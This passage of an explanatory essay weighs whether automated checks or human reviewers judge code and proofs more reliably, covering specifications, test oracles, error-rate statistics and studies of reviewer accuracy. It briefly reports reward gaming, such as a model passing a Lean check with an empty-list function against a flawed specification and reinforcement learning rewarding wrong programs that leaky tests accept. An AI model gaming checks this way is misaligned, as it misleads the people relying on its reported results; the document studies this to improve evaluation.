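# Whether automated evaluation is more reliable than human judgment for correctness in code and mathematics

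## What does it mean to say that an automated check is more reliable than a person?

Automated evaluation of correctness uses a mechanical procedure instead of a human reader to decide whether a program or a mathematical result is right. The procedure may run the program on trial inputs, compare a final answer with a stored one, check a formal proof step by step, or ask a language model to judge the work. Software engineers have long used such checks, and AI developers now apply them on a very large scale to the output of language models. The checks are attractive partly because they are cheaper than human judgment and partly because people believe machines make fewer mistakes at this kind of work. *A Survey on Test Oracles* says that human judges of program behaviour are "error-prone, slow, and very expensive", while automated ones are usually "much more reliable".

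### Stating the claim

Speed and cost are easy to compare. Reliability is harder, because the bare sentence "the check is more reliable than a person" leaves out most of what one would need in order to test it. A testable version starts from a population of solutions, for instance all the patches that a coding model submits for a set of bug reports. Let G(s) be the true verdict on a solution s, C(s) the verdict of the check, and H(s) the verdict of a competent reviewer who has a stated amount of time. The check is more reliable on that population if

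P(C(s) = G(s)) > P(H(s) = G(s)),

that is, if its verdicts match the truth more often than the reviewer's do.

Whether an automated check is more reliable than a person can depend on what is being checked and, just as much, on how long the person has. A test suite that catches most honest mistakes may do badly on programs that someone adjusted until they passed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A reviewer with ten minutes per answer would rarely do better than an automated comparison with a stored solution, but given a week might discover that the stored solution is wrong.

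Reliability is hard to measure because the true answer is rarely known. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Researchers therefore use an adjudicated verdict instead, which they reach by investigating an item further, usually after first judgments have disagreed. Barr and colleagues also mention a philosophical position on which human judges can be correct by definition, because correctness is ultimately a human assessment. That view settles the comparison before any data are collected, so the claim that an automated check is more reliable than a person needs a standard independent of the reviewer's own judgment.

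### Correct with respect to what?

The standard for correctness is the specification, which states what a program must do or what a theorem claims. A program is correct if it does what its specification states, and a proof is correct if it establishes the claim. Correctness can therefore be checked, but the specification can fail to state what its author intended.

Suppose a programmer who wants a function to sort a list of numbers writes down the requirement that no number in the output may come before a smaller one. A function that turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3] meets this requirement even though it drops a 3. A check that compares the function with the written requirement is right, by that requirement, to pass it, but the programmer would still call the function broken.

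The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the Software Foundations textbook on machine-checked proof, includes both conditions in its definition of a correct sorting algorithm. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes groups of non-experts who used a program verifier on two sorting routines. Every group with a consistent specification could prove that the output was sorted, but proving the rearrangement condition was the hard part. Three groups wrote specifications that contradicted themselves. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so their routines could pass the verifier whether or not they were correct.

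*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker case. Language models had to write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs met a formal specification. One specification was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its key condition was that a number belongs to the result exactly when it belongs to the input and occurs once in the result. A model submitted a function that always returns the empty list, and the proof assistant Lean accepted the proof. No number belongs to an empty list or occurs in it once, so both sides of the condition are false for every number and the condition holds. The task file also contained a worked example with the expected output [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], which the empty list does not match, but the example was in a comment, which the proof checker ignores.

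Dropping duplicates was the goal in this task and a bug in the earlier one, and a reader could not tell which from the code alone. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an older edition of the textbook chapter, states that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". It gives two separate definitions of "sorted" and sets out to prove them equivalent, which raises confidence that the definition is the intended one without proving it.

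### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced a form of this difficulty long before language models existed. Barr and colleagues use "test oracle" to mean a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the program under test. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on 1900 and see that it returns "false". To know that "false" is correct, they need a rule that is not in the program's output, namely that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

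Most programs have no such rule, and some are written to find an answer nobody knows yet. The survey by Barr and colleagues describes the alternatives. A formal specification can serve as the oracle where one exists. Otherwise, a tester can compare the program with a version written by an independent team or with its own previous release, or check relations that must hold between two runs of the same program. A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. When these methods fall short, the last resort is a person, who may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

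An automated check usually still relies on human judgment, because it applies a judgment that somebody made while writing the test to every later program. Comparing the check with a reviewer then means comparing the reviewer's judgment of the program with an earlier judgment by someone else, who may have had more time, or may have been thinking of a different program.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish how a check reaches a verdict from the source one would cite to defend that verdict. Two assertions can look identical although one encodes a written requirement and the other only a language model's guess. Just over half of the studies in their review reach a verdict without a specification. Their ranking of sources is conceptual. It reflects how well one could defend a verdict and does not measure error rates. The clearest hazard is a test that treats existing code as the standard. *On the Risks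 of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which model-written tests tended to record what the code did rather than what its programmers intended. If the code is faulty, such a test still passes and looks like a success.

### Four kinds of check

**Running tests.** A test suite is a set of inputs with expected behaviour. In SWE-bench, a benchmark in which language models repair real open-source Python projects, each task comes from a bug report that developers have already resolved, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The model's patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. It must also pass tests that passed both before and after, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Running the tests gives the same result each time if the software environment is stable, but OpenAI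 found that setting one up reliably was sometimes difficult. Passing on these inputs doesn't prove that the code works on all inputs, because they are only a sample, and rarely a random one. People also choose the inputs and the expected behaviour. In one SWE-bench task, the reported bug is that a function ignores its "copy" parameter. The test requires a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the developers settled on in a discussion that isn't shown to the model, so a patch that simply makes the parameter work will fail.

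As that case shows, passing all the tests is necessary for correctness only if the tests require nothing beyond the specification. This qualifies the common description of tests that *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adopts, in which passing all public tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

**Comparing with an answer key.** Many mathematical problems have a definite final answer, which a program can compare with a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides the procedure into extracting the answer, normalising its form and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference. On FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and scores one point or none. The comparison is deterministic, but people had to write the rules by which "1/2" and "0.5" count as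 equal and work out the answer key. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. A correct final answer also makes it only probable that the solution is sound, since flawed steps can produce the right number. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether such a case counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward.

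In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each proof follows the rules of the logic. Related tools such as Dafny leave much of the proof work to automatic solvers. The check doesn't rely on sampling, so a proof that a function sorts correctly covers every possible list. Human choices matter mostly in the formal statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes that statement. Someone must also decide which shortcuts to forbid. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Bursuc and colleagues scanned submissions for this and other known bypasses before counting a success.

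A model grader is a language model that reads a solution, sometimes beside a reference answer or a marking scheme, and returns a verdict or a mark. People choose the prompt, the marking scheme and the pass mark. An operator can fix the settings so that the same text tends to get the same verdict, but nothing ties that verdict to the specification in the way that executing code or checking a proof with a kernel does. The verdict is a statistical judgment, which makes a model grader closer to a human reviewer than to a test suite. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* notes that nothing in a model grader's structure protects against rejecting valid work. Mughal and Bilal point out that the label "LLM as a judge" names only the mechanism, since the grader may be relying on a specification, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on its training.

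### Two errors, and the trouble with repeatability

A check can err in two directions. A wrong acceptance passes an incorrect solution; a wrong rejection fails a correct one. Much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi define their rates as conditional probabilities:

- wrong-acceptance rate = P(pass | incorrect)
- wrong-rejection rate = P(fail | correct)

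The sort that drops duplicates is a wrong acceptance if we judge it by what the programmer intended, and the patch without the deprecation warning is a wrong rejection if we judge it by the bug report. A check's overall agreement with the truth combines its rates of these two errors, with weights that depend on the base rate, the share of submissions that are correct. Two checks with the same overall agreement can therefore have very different rates of each error.

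Barr and colleagues use terms from logic, calling a test oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. They write that, in general, no test oracle can be both. These definitions apply to single behaviours of a program, so a test suite may pass a bad program even if every individual verdict is right. Suites are finite, and the fault may appear only on an input that nobody tried. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) names over-trust as its main risk for this reason, since people easily mistake a passing suite for proof.

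Repeatability is easily mistaken for accuracy. A check is repeatable if the same input always gets the same verdict, and accurate if the verdict is right, but repeatability is very weak evidence of accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. When such a suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time. Answer checkers have similar faults. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a wrong acceptance that depends on the size of the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepts answers that are off by one every time the reference is 10,000 or more.

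Random errors are easier to correct, because repeating the check exposes them. Barr and colleagues show that a randomized oracle can reach any desired confidence through repeated sampling, provided that it beats a coin flip by a clear margin on the item being checked. A model grader that is misled by a particular style of argument may do worse than a coin flip on arguments in that style, and repeating the check then increases confidence in the wrong verdict.

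People's judgments are less repeatable than test suite results. That is a defect, but a useful one, because disagreement between two reviewers marks an item worth a second look. Rerunning an unchanged test suite gives no comparable warning. OpenAI had three developers label each SWE-bench sample and kept the most severe label, reasoning that a reader can easily miss a problem.

### Why the question matters now

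Programmers used to be the main users of verdicts from automated checks, and they could look at a failing test and overrule it. Those verdicts are now also used to train the models that write the programs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a check scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models rest on this method. Zhang observes that it treats a pass as ground truth, so a check that accepts a wrong program keeps rewarding the model for writing it. Proof checkers are used in the same way. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training a model on verdicts from Dafny and seeing the reward climb quickly. It cautions that the climb does not by itself establish better verification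 ability, and then looks for degenerate strategies that could explain it.

Benchmark scores depend on the same verdicts. A result on SWE-bench or FrontierMath is a count of passes, so errors in the tests or answer key change the score. OpenAI complained in 2024 that faulty tests made models look weaker than they were, but tests that accept wrong answers make models look stronger.

Research claims also rely on automated checks. Bursuc and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs of olympiad problems as evidence of progress, and imagine a future in which people write only specifications and machines write the programs. If nobody reads a program, the verifier's result is the main evidence that it works. Their benchmark counts a task as solved if the program passes the verifier and a scan finds no known bypasses, so the sorting function that returns an empty list would count as a solution.

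## What evidence would settle the comparison?

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test for a disease, because they usually have to measure its error rate against an older method that is sometimes wrong too. Their statistical methods also apply to code and mathematics, because a blood test and a test suite both sort items into two groups and can err in either direction.

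### The design of a fair study

In a fair study, human reviewers and the automated check evaluate the same solutions. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a statistics text, calls this a paired design. In an unpaired design, each solution goes to either a reviewer or the check, so a reviewer who happens to receive the harder patches looks worse than the check just because of the assignment.

The researchers also need to establish whether each solution is correct without relying on either judge. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect standard. One method they describe combines several imperfect tests into a reference but excludes the test being evaluated, because a test that helps define the reference will agree with it too often. They also warn of verification bias, which arises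 when researchers establish the truth for only some items and ignore the rest. In a study by the evaluation organisation METR, for example, project maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed a test suite, so they could find patches the suite had wrongly accepted but not those it had wrongly rejected.

Researchers should report who the reviewers were, how long they had, and what they could use, including whether they saw the test suite's results before deciding, because a reviewer who did isn't judging independently of the tests.

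Finally, the study should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a single figure can hide a high rate of one kind of error. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with two experienced human annotators at judging the quality of benchmark tasks. When GPT-5 flagged a task, it was right 95% of the time, against 96% for each annotator. But it missed 63% of the tasks it should have flagged, while the annotators missed 1% and 4%. GPT-5 did raise fewer false alarms, at 15% against 31%. The published false-alarm rates are all consistent with a sample of only 26 tasks that should not have been flagged. If that was the sample, GPT-5's advantage is four tasks.

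### Why the base rate and the costs matter

Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are correct. People wrongly accept 15% of the incorrect ones and wrongly reject 10% of the correct ones. An automated check wrongly accepts 5% and wrongly rejects 20%. The table shows the expected results for this batch and for one with the same error rates but only 50 correct solutions.

| | People, 600 correct | Check, 600 correct | People, 50 correct | Check, 50 correct |
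|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | 60 | 20 | 142.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong rejections | 60 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| All errors | 120 | 140 | 147.5 | 57.5 |
| Solutions accepted | 600 | 500 | 187.5 | 87.5 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 10% | 4% | 76% | 54% |

In the first batch, people make fewer errors than the automated check, but the work they accept is wrong more than twice as often. In the second batch, the check does better on both measures, but more than half of what it accepts is still wrong. Each judge's error rates are the same in both batches, but the second has so many incorrect solutions that even a small rate of wrong acceptance lets through more incorrect solutions than correct ones. With these error rates, the two judges make the same number of errors when exactly half the solutions are correct.

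Calling one method "more reliable" therefore requires stating how much each kind of error matters. In the first batch, the check makes 40 fewer wrong acceptances and 60 more wrong rejections than people do, so it is better if a wrong acceptance matters more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong rejection. A team that merges accepted patches straight into a payment system would probably weigh wrong acceptances that heavily, but a team that is short of usable patches and reads every accepted one anyway might not. In the second batch, the check is better unless a wrong rejection matters more than 19 times as much as a wrong acceptance.

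All these error rates may change once somebody optimises the solutions to pass the check.

### Testing the difference

A difference of 20 errors in 1,000 could be luck. The usual way to find out in a paired study is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores every solution on which both judges are right or both are wrong, since those can't favour either. Let b be the number of solutions on which only the check is wrong, and c the number on which only the person is wrong. If the two are equally reliable, each of these b + c solutions is like a coin flip, and b and c should be close. The test statistic is

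(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

If people and the check err independently in the first batch, they should share about 15 errors. The check alone would then be wrong on 125 solutions and people alone on 105, giving a statistic of 400/230, or about 1.7. This is no evidence that either judge makes fewer errors overall.

Running the test separately on incorrect and correct solutions gives a very different result. Among the incorrect solutions, only people err on 57 and only the check errs on 17, for a statistic of about 22. Among the correct solutions, only people err on 48 and only the check errs on 108, for a statistic of about 23. These large differences are in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel in the overall test.

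When there are fewer than about 25 disagreements, researchers usually calculate the coin-flip probability exactly instead of using the test's 3.84 threshold. The basic version of the test also assumes that the items are independent, but ten attempts by one model at the same bug are not independent.

### When the reference is wrong too

All of this arithmetic assumes that the researchers know which solutions are correct. In practice, they often use human labels as the truth. Suppose that those labels are 90% accurate, that a check is 98% accurate, and that their errors are independent. With only two possible verdicts, the check and the labels agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

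0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884.

The check therefore scores 88.4% against the human labels, although it makes a fifth as many errors as the people who wrote them. A perfect check would score 90%, and a grader that copied every human mistake would score 100%.

A study that treats one set of human labels as truth can't show that an automated check is more accurate than those labels, because it assumes they are perfect. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of the same mistake in medicine. Researchers judge new malaria tests against expert microscopy, even though they usually don't know how accurate the microscopist is. Ignoring the microscopist's errors can make a new test look worse than it is. Using a more senior judge doesn't solve this problem. Walter and Irwig point out that assuming a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis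 biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

Researchers who know how accurate the labels are can correct for it. If the labels have accuracy r and errors are independent, then

accuracy of the check = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

In the example this is (0.884 − 0.10)/0.80, which recovers the true 98%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven correction methods of this general kind. But the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 112.5% for the grader that copies human mistakes, because it wrongly assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the human ones. For a grader that copied only some of those mistakes, the result would also be too high, but it would look plausible.

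### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Many studies report how closely two judges agree instead of how often each is right. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

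Kappa doesn't show which judge is right, or whether either is, since two judges who make exactly the same mistakes get a kappa of 1. It also depends on the base rate. In the worked example, again with independent errors, people and the check agree on 77% of the first batch, and kappa is 0.54. In the second batch they agree on 81%, yet kappa falls to 0.22. The error rates are the same in both batches, but nearly everything in the second deserves rejection, so much more of the agreement is expected by chance. Ausvet's *Compare two tests*, an online calculator for diagnostic tests, reports kappa together with separate figures for positive and negative agreement and McNemar's test, which makes the effect of the base rate easier to notice.

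Correlation has a different weakness, because it ignores a constant difference between two sets of marks. Suppose four proofs deserve 0, 1, 2 and 3 marks out of 5, and a lenient grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but if the pass mark is 4, the grader has passed two proofs that should fail.

A study of undergraduate proofs shows how hard such figures are to interpret. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) had human experts independently mark each of 65 answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two sets of marks were identical for only 32% of the answers and correlated at 0.49. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and reconciled the marks. A separate language model converted each automated system's feedback into a mark. The best system's marks correlated with the reconciled ones at 0.57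 or more, depending on which model converted the feedback.

The best system's 0.57 is its correlation with the reconciled marks, while 0.49 is the correlation between the two human markers, so the gap doesn't show that the system marked better than a person. Reconciled marks draw on two readings and should contain less random error than either. If the errors in the two sets of marks are independent and equally large, a third person of the same skill would correlate at about 0.57 with the average of the two, and at 0.70 with perfect marks. On those assumptions, the best system did about as well as another human marker would have. Gohr and colleagues claim only that the good systems match or slightly exceed the agreement between people. They chose not to report how well the original markers fit the reconciled marks, because those marks derive from the markers' own.

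Some of the disagreement between markers may not be about correctness. Gohr and colleagues cite an earlier study of mathematics professors, whose marks varied more because they disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because they misjudged the proof. A study of correctness would do better to ask each marker whether the proof is valid, separately from the mark they give it.

### What several sets of labels can show

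If several people label each item, their labels can show, under certain assumptions, that a model is more accurate than the average person. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove two bounds that don't require the true answers. The average person's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between pairs of people, including each person's perfect agreement with themselves. The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the combined human label, such as the majority vote. If the model's lower bound is above the upper bound for people, the model is more accurate than the average person.

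If three people are each 90% accurate and err independently, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and the first bound puts their average accuracy at no more than 93.8%. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, and the 98% accurate check agrees with it on 95.3% of items. Because 95.3% is above the 93.8% bound, three sets of labels can show that the check is more accurate than the average person, which one set could not.

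The bound for people assumes that when one person is right about an item, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right. The bound for the model assumes that when the combined human label is wrong, the model is still more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If there are only two possible verdicts, the model must be right more than half the time on the items where the combined human label is wrong. A grader that copies human mistakes fails this condition, and the method would wrongly certify it. The condition is also doubtful for a model grader trained on human marks. Xu and colleagues found that both assumptions held on simple picture puzzles with known answers, and they recommend collecting a few true labels before relying on the assumptions elsewhere.

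The method also needs a lot of data. In an analysis of language tasks, one model scored about three points above the estimated human bound on 1,821 sentences labelled for sentiment, but the confidence that it was better than humans was no more than 62%. The confidence was more than 99.9% for another model, which led by four points on 10,000 sentence pairs.

### Establishing the truth item by item

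A more direct remedy is adjudication. Since adjudicating every solution is expensive, researchers often do it only where first judgments disagree. If human labels are 90% accurate, an automated check is 98% accurate and their errors are independent, the two would disagree on 116 of 1,000 solutions. A careful adjudicator would find that the people were wrong on 98 of these and the check on 18. Adjudication would miss only the two solutions on which both were wrong, because there the labels and the check agree.

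Suppose that a person and a model grader each misjudge 100 of 1,000 solutions, and that 80 of the solutions they misjudge are the same. They disagree on only 40. An adjudicator who reviews only those 40 finds 20 errors by each and concludes that both are 98% accurate, when both are 90% accurate.

Adjudicating only the disagreements can show which judge makes more errors, because shared errors add equally to both totals. It can't show how often either judge is wrong, so it can't establish whether either is good enough to rely on alone. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against the medical version of this procedure because its estimates are biased. Some have proposed also adjudicating a sample of the agreements, but the reviewers say more research is needed to establish whether this removes enough of the bias. The sample has to be fairly large. If an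 adjudicator checks 100 randomly chosen agreements and finds no error, the true rate of shared errors among the agreements could still be about 3%. In the study by Gohr and colleagues, 21 of the 65 answers received the same mark twice, and the reconciliation left those marks unchanged.

Adjudicators should have more time than the original reviewers and should not know which verdict came from the automated check. If they know, they may defer to the check or distrust it, and the rulings treated as correct will then partly reflect their opinion of the check.

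Researchers can avoid adjudication by planting a mistake in a sound solution and seeing who catches it, because they already know where the fault is. Gohr and colleagues deliberately wrote some of their answers to contain common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to test software that reads test logs. They altered test conditions to force a failure, and kept the software only if it reported one. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in other ways. They also measure only wrong acceptance, so to measure wrong rejection, researchers have to include solutions known to be correct.

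The strongest evidence that a program was wrongly accepted is an executable counterexample, an input on which the program violates its specification. Anyone can rerun it, so it doesn't matter who found it. A single run on the worked example would have exposed the function that always returns an empty list. In mathematics, a counterexample can also show that a proof was wrongly accepted, when the proof relies on a false general claim.

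A counterexample proves that a solution is wrong, but failing to find one may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough. A wrong-acceptance rate based on counterexamples is therefore a minimum and tends to rise as researchers search longer.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Latent-class models can also estimate error rates from the pattern of verdicts alone, by treating the true status of each item as a hidden variable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed one for patient records in which the true response was unavailable. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to observers who seem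 accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two judges are enough if they both examine two groups of items with different base rates. Call the base rate in one group π, and give each judge a wrong-acceptance rate a and a wrong-rejection rate r. If errors are independent once the true status is fixed, then

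P(both accept) = π(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + (1 − π)a₁a₂,

with similar equations for the other combinations of verdicts. Each group supplies three independent proportions, so two groups supply six. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each judge and a base rate for each group. With only one group there would be five unknowns and three proportions, and many different answers would fit equally well.

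To use this for code, a researcher could have a reviewer and a test suite judge patches from a strong model and a weak one. There are only six unknowns if each judge has the same error rates in both groups. That may well be false, since a weak model's mistakes are probably easier to spot.

The assumption of independent errors is even more troublesome. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often violate it because they work in similar ways, or because severe cases are easier for all of them to detect. The same problem arises with code. If a reviewer and the author of a test suite both forget that 1900 was not a leap year, they will accept the same faulty program. Their agreement raises the model's estimate that the program is correct, so the model underestimates how often both of them wrongly accept.

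Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several scenarios, with 500 patients and five tests in each dataset, so that they knew the tests' true error rates. When tests tended to err together but the model assumed that they did not, the estimated error rates were biased and the stated margins of uncertainty were unreliable. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also substantially biased the estimates. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

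The researcher still has to decide how the errors are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which statistical models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different error rates. Researchers could not tell from the verdicts alone which model was right.

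## How often do human experts misjudge code and proofs?

Human error is easiest to measure in code, because an experimenter can give people a program with known faults and count how many they report. There are few such experiments in research mathematics, where the evidence consists mainly of mistakes found years after publication and referees' verdicts on proofs written by AI systems.

### Hunting for known faults

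In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced programmers a short text-formatting program that contained 15 known errors. One group ran the program with only its specification. A second group could also read the source code. The rest read the code in teams of three. Programmers in the first group found an average of 4.5 errors and those in the second found 5.4. The teams found an average of 5.7, so even they missed more than 60% of the errors. Individual results varied widely, and the teams spent much more working time per error found.

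In a larger experiment, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for 34 faults in four small programs (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1987). For code reading, participants worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined those descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared the result with the specification. For functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification without seeing the code. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement.

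On average, participants found roughly half of the faults. The professionals found the most by reading and the fewest by structural testing. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing, and the other did equally well with all three techniques. Reading was best at finding interface faults, where parts of a program pass data to each other incorrectly, and functional testing was best at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. Readers gave the most accurate estimates of how many faults they had found, and functional testers the least accurate.

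Neither experiment fully compares a person with an automated check, because the testers had to judge each output's correctness themselves. Myers later wrote in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) that people often overlook errors whose symptoms are plainly visible in the output. An automated suite removes that weakness, although people still have to supply its inputs and expected outputs.

The share of faults that reviewers find also doesn't measure how often they misjudge a program. A reviewer who finds only one of 15 faults still correctly rejects the program. Suppose a reviewer has a 38% chance of noticing each fault, the average for Myers's teams, and the chances are independent. The reviewer would then accept a program with one fault 62% of the time, and a program with 15 faults less than 0.1% of the time. Low detection rates therefore matter most for code that is nearly right, such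 as a patch that has passed its tests but still has one fault. Since every program in both experiments was faulty, neither experiment can show how often reviewers reject correct code.

### What reviewers report at work

Outside experiments, most reviewers today read a colleague's proposed change on a screen, leave comments and approve it. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Managers and programmers named finding defects as the main reason for review. But only about 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects, many of them small logic errors, while about twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked.

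Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius had reached a similar result in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009). Using a broad definition of "defect", they classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the defects made the code harder to understand or change but had no effect on what the software visibly did.

These studies count only the faults reviewers found, so the number they missed is unknown. A low share of functional defects could mean that reviewers overlook them or that earlier testing had already removed most of them. The figures do show that much of the benefit of code review is something other than correctness. A team that replaced its reviewers with a test suite could lose most of what the reviewers contribute, even if the suite's results were always right.

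Controlled evidence on how well people review AI-written code is scarce. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, reports a related experiment on how an AI-written review affects human reviewers. The 29 experts tended to focus on the places the language model had flagged. Those who started from an AI-written review found more minor problems than those who worked alone, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. Reviewers who focus on what the model flags will tend to miss the faults it misses.

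### What a referee certifies

Review is slower in mathematics. A journal editor usually sends a submitted proof to one or two specialists, who are rarely paid and may take months. They judge whether the result is new and interesting as well as whether it is right. To check that it is right, a referee typically studies the main idea and the steps that look risky, checks some of the calculations, and trusts the cited theorems. Few referees check every line. The panel that spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not certify all of it.

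Acceptance therefore means that competent people found the argument convincing after a partial check. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) assesses ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It notes that an audit can examine the evidence for a proof without reconstructing every line, and that readers need to know which arguments the auditor reconstructed and which the auditor accepted from the literature. Journals seldom publish that information about their referees' work.

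Experts can miss an error in a proof for years. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, describes a mistake in his own paper from the early 1990s, which supported much of his later work. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used its results. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only when he lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not stand as he had stated it. He proved a weaker and more complicated version, which was enough for the applications.

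Voevodsky's second case lasted longer. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about structures called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step in their proof. Other mathematicians could not easily tell whether the mistake was in the original proof or in Simpson's counterexample. Voevodsky continued to believe the proof until the autumn of 2013.

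He blamed the first error on how mathematicians read. He concluded that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments already known to be correct. This undermines the common assurance that an important proof must be sound because many people have used it, since many of them may have trusted the same lemma without checking it. The results that depended on the faulty lemma in the first case survived, which shows that a theorem can be true even when its proof is wrong.

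### How many published proofs are wrong?

Measuring the error rate in mathematical proofs would require giving experts enough time to check every proof in a random sample of papers. Nobody seems to have done this for pure mathematics, so any percentage quoted for the field is a guess. Two famous mistakes by one mathematician can't establish an error rate, and neither can counts of published corrections, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

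The closest large survey, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), covers a different kind of paper. It used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading AI conferences and one journal. The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them concerned mathematics or formulas. One published proof, for example, relied on two graphs with the same summary having the same nodes, which did not follow from its assumptions.

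To test the model's reliability, the researchers checked 316 of the mistakes it had flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the model caught 60%. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the 316 flagged mistakes came only from papers in which the model had flagged something potentially serious, and the planted errors may not have been typical.

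Most of the mistakes were minor. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one that the model classified as potentially substantive. Bianchi and colleagues use that label for anything that might confuse a typical reader as well as for invalid proofs, so the survey doesn't measure how often theorems are false, even in AI research. It is even less informative about pure mathematics, where the proof is usually the main content of a paper rather than a supplement to experiments. It does show that reviewers at selective venues routinely pass papers containing errors that a second reader can confirm.

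### First Proof: experts judge AI-written proofs

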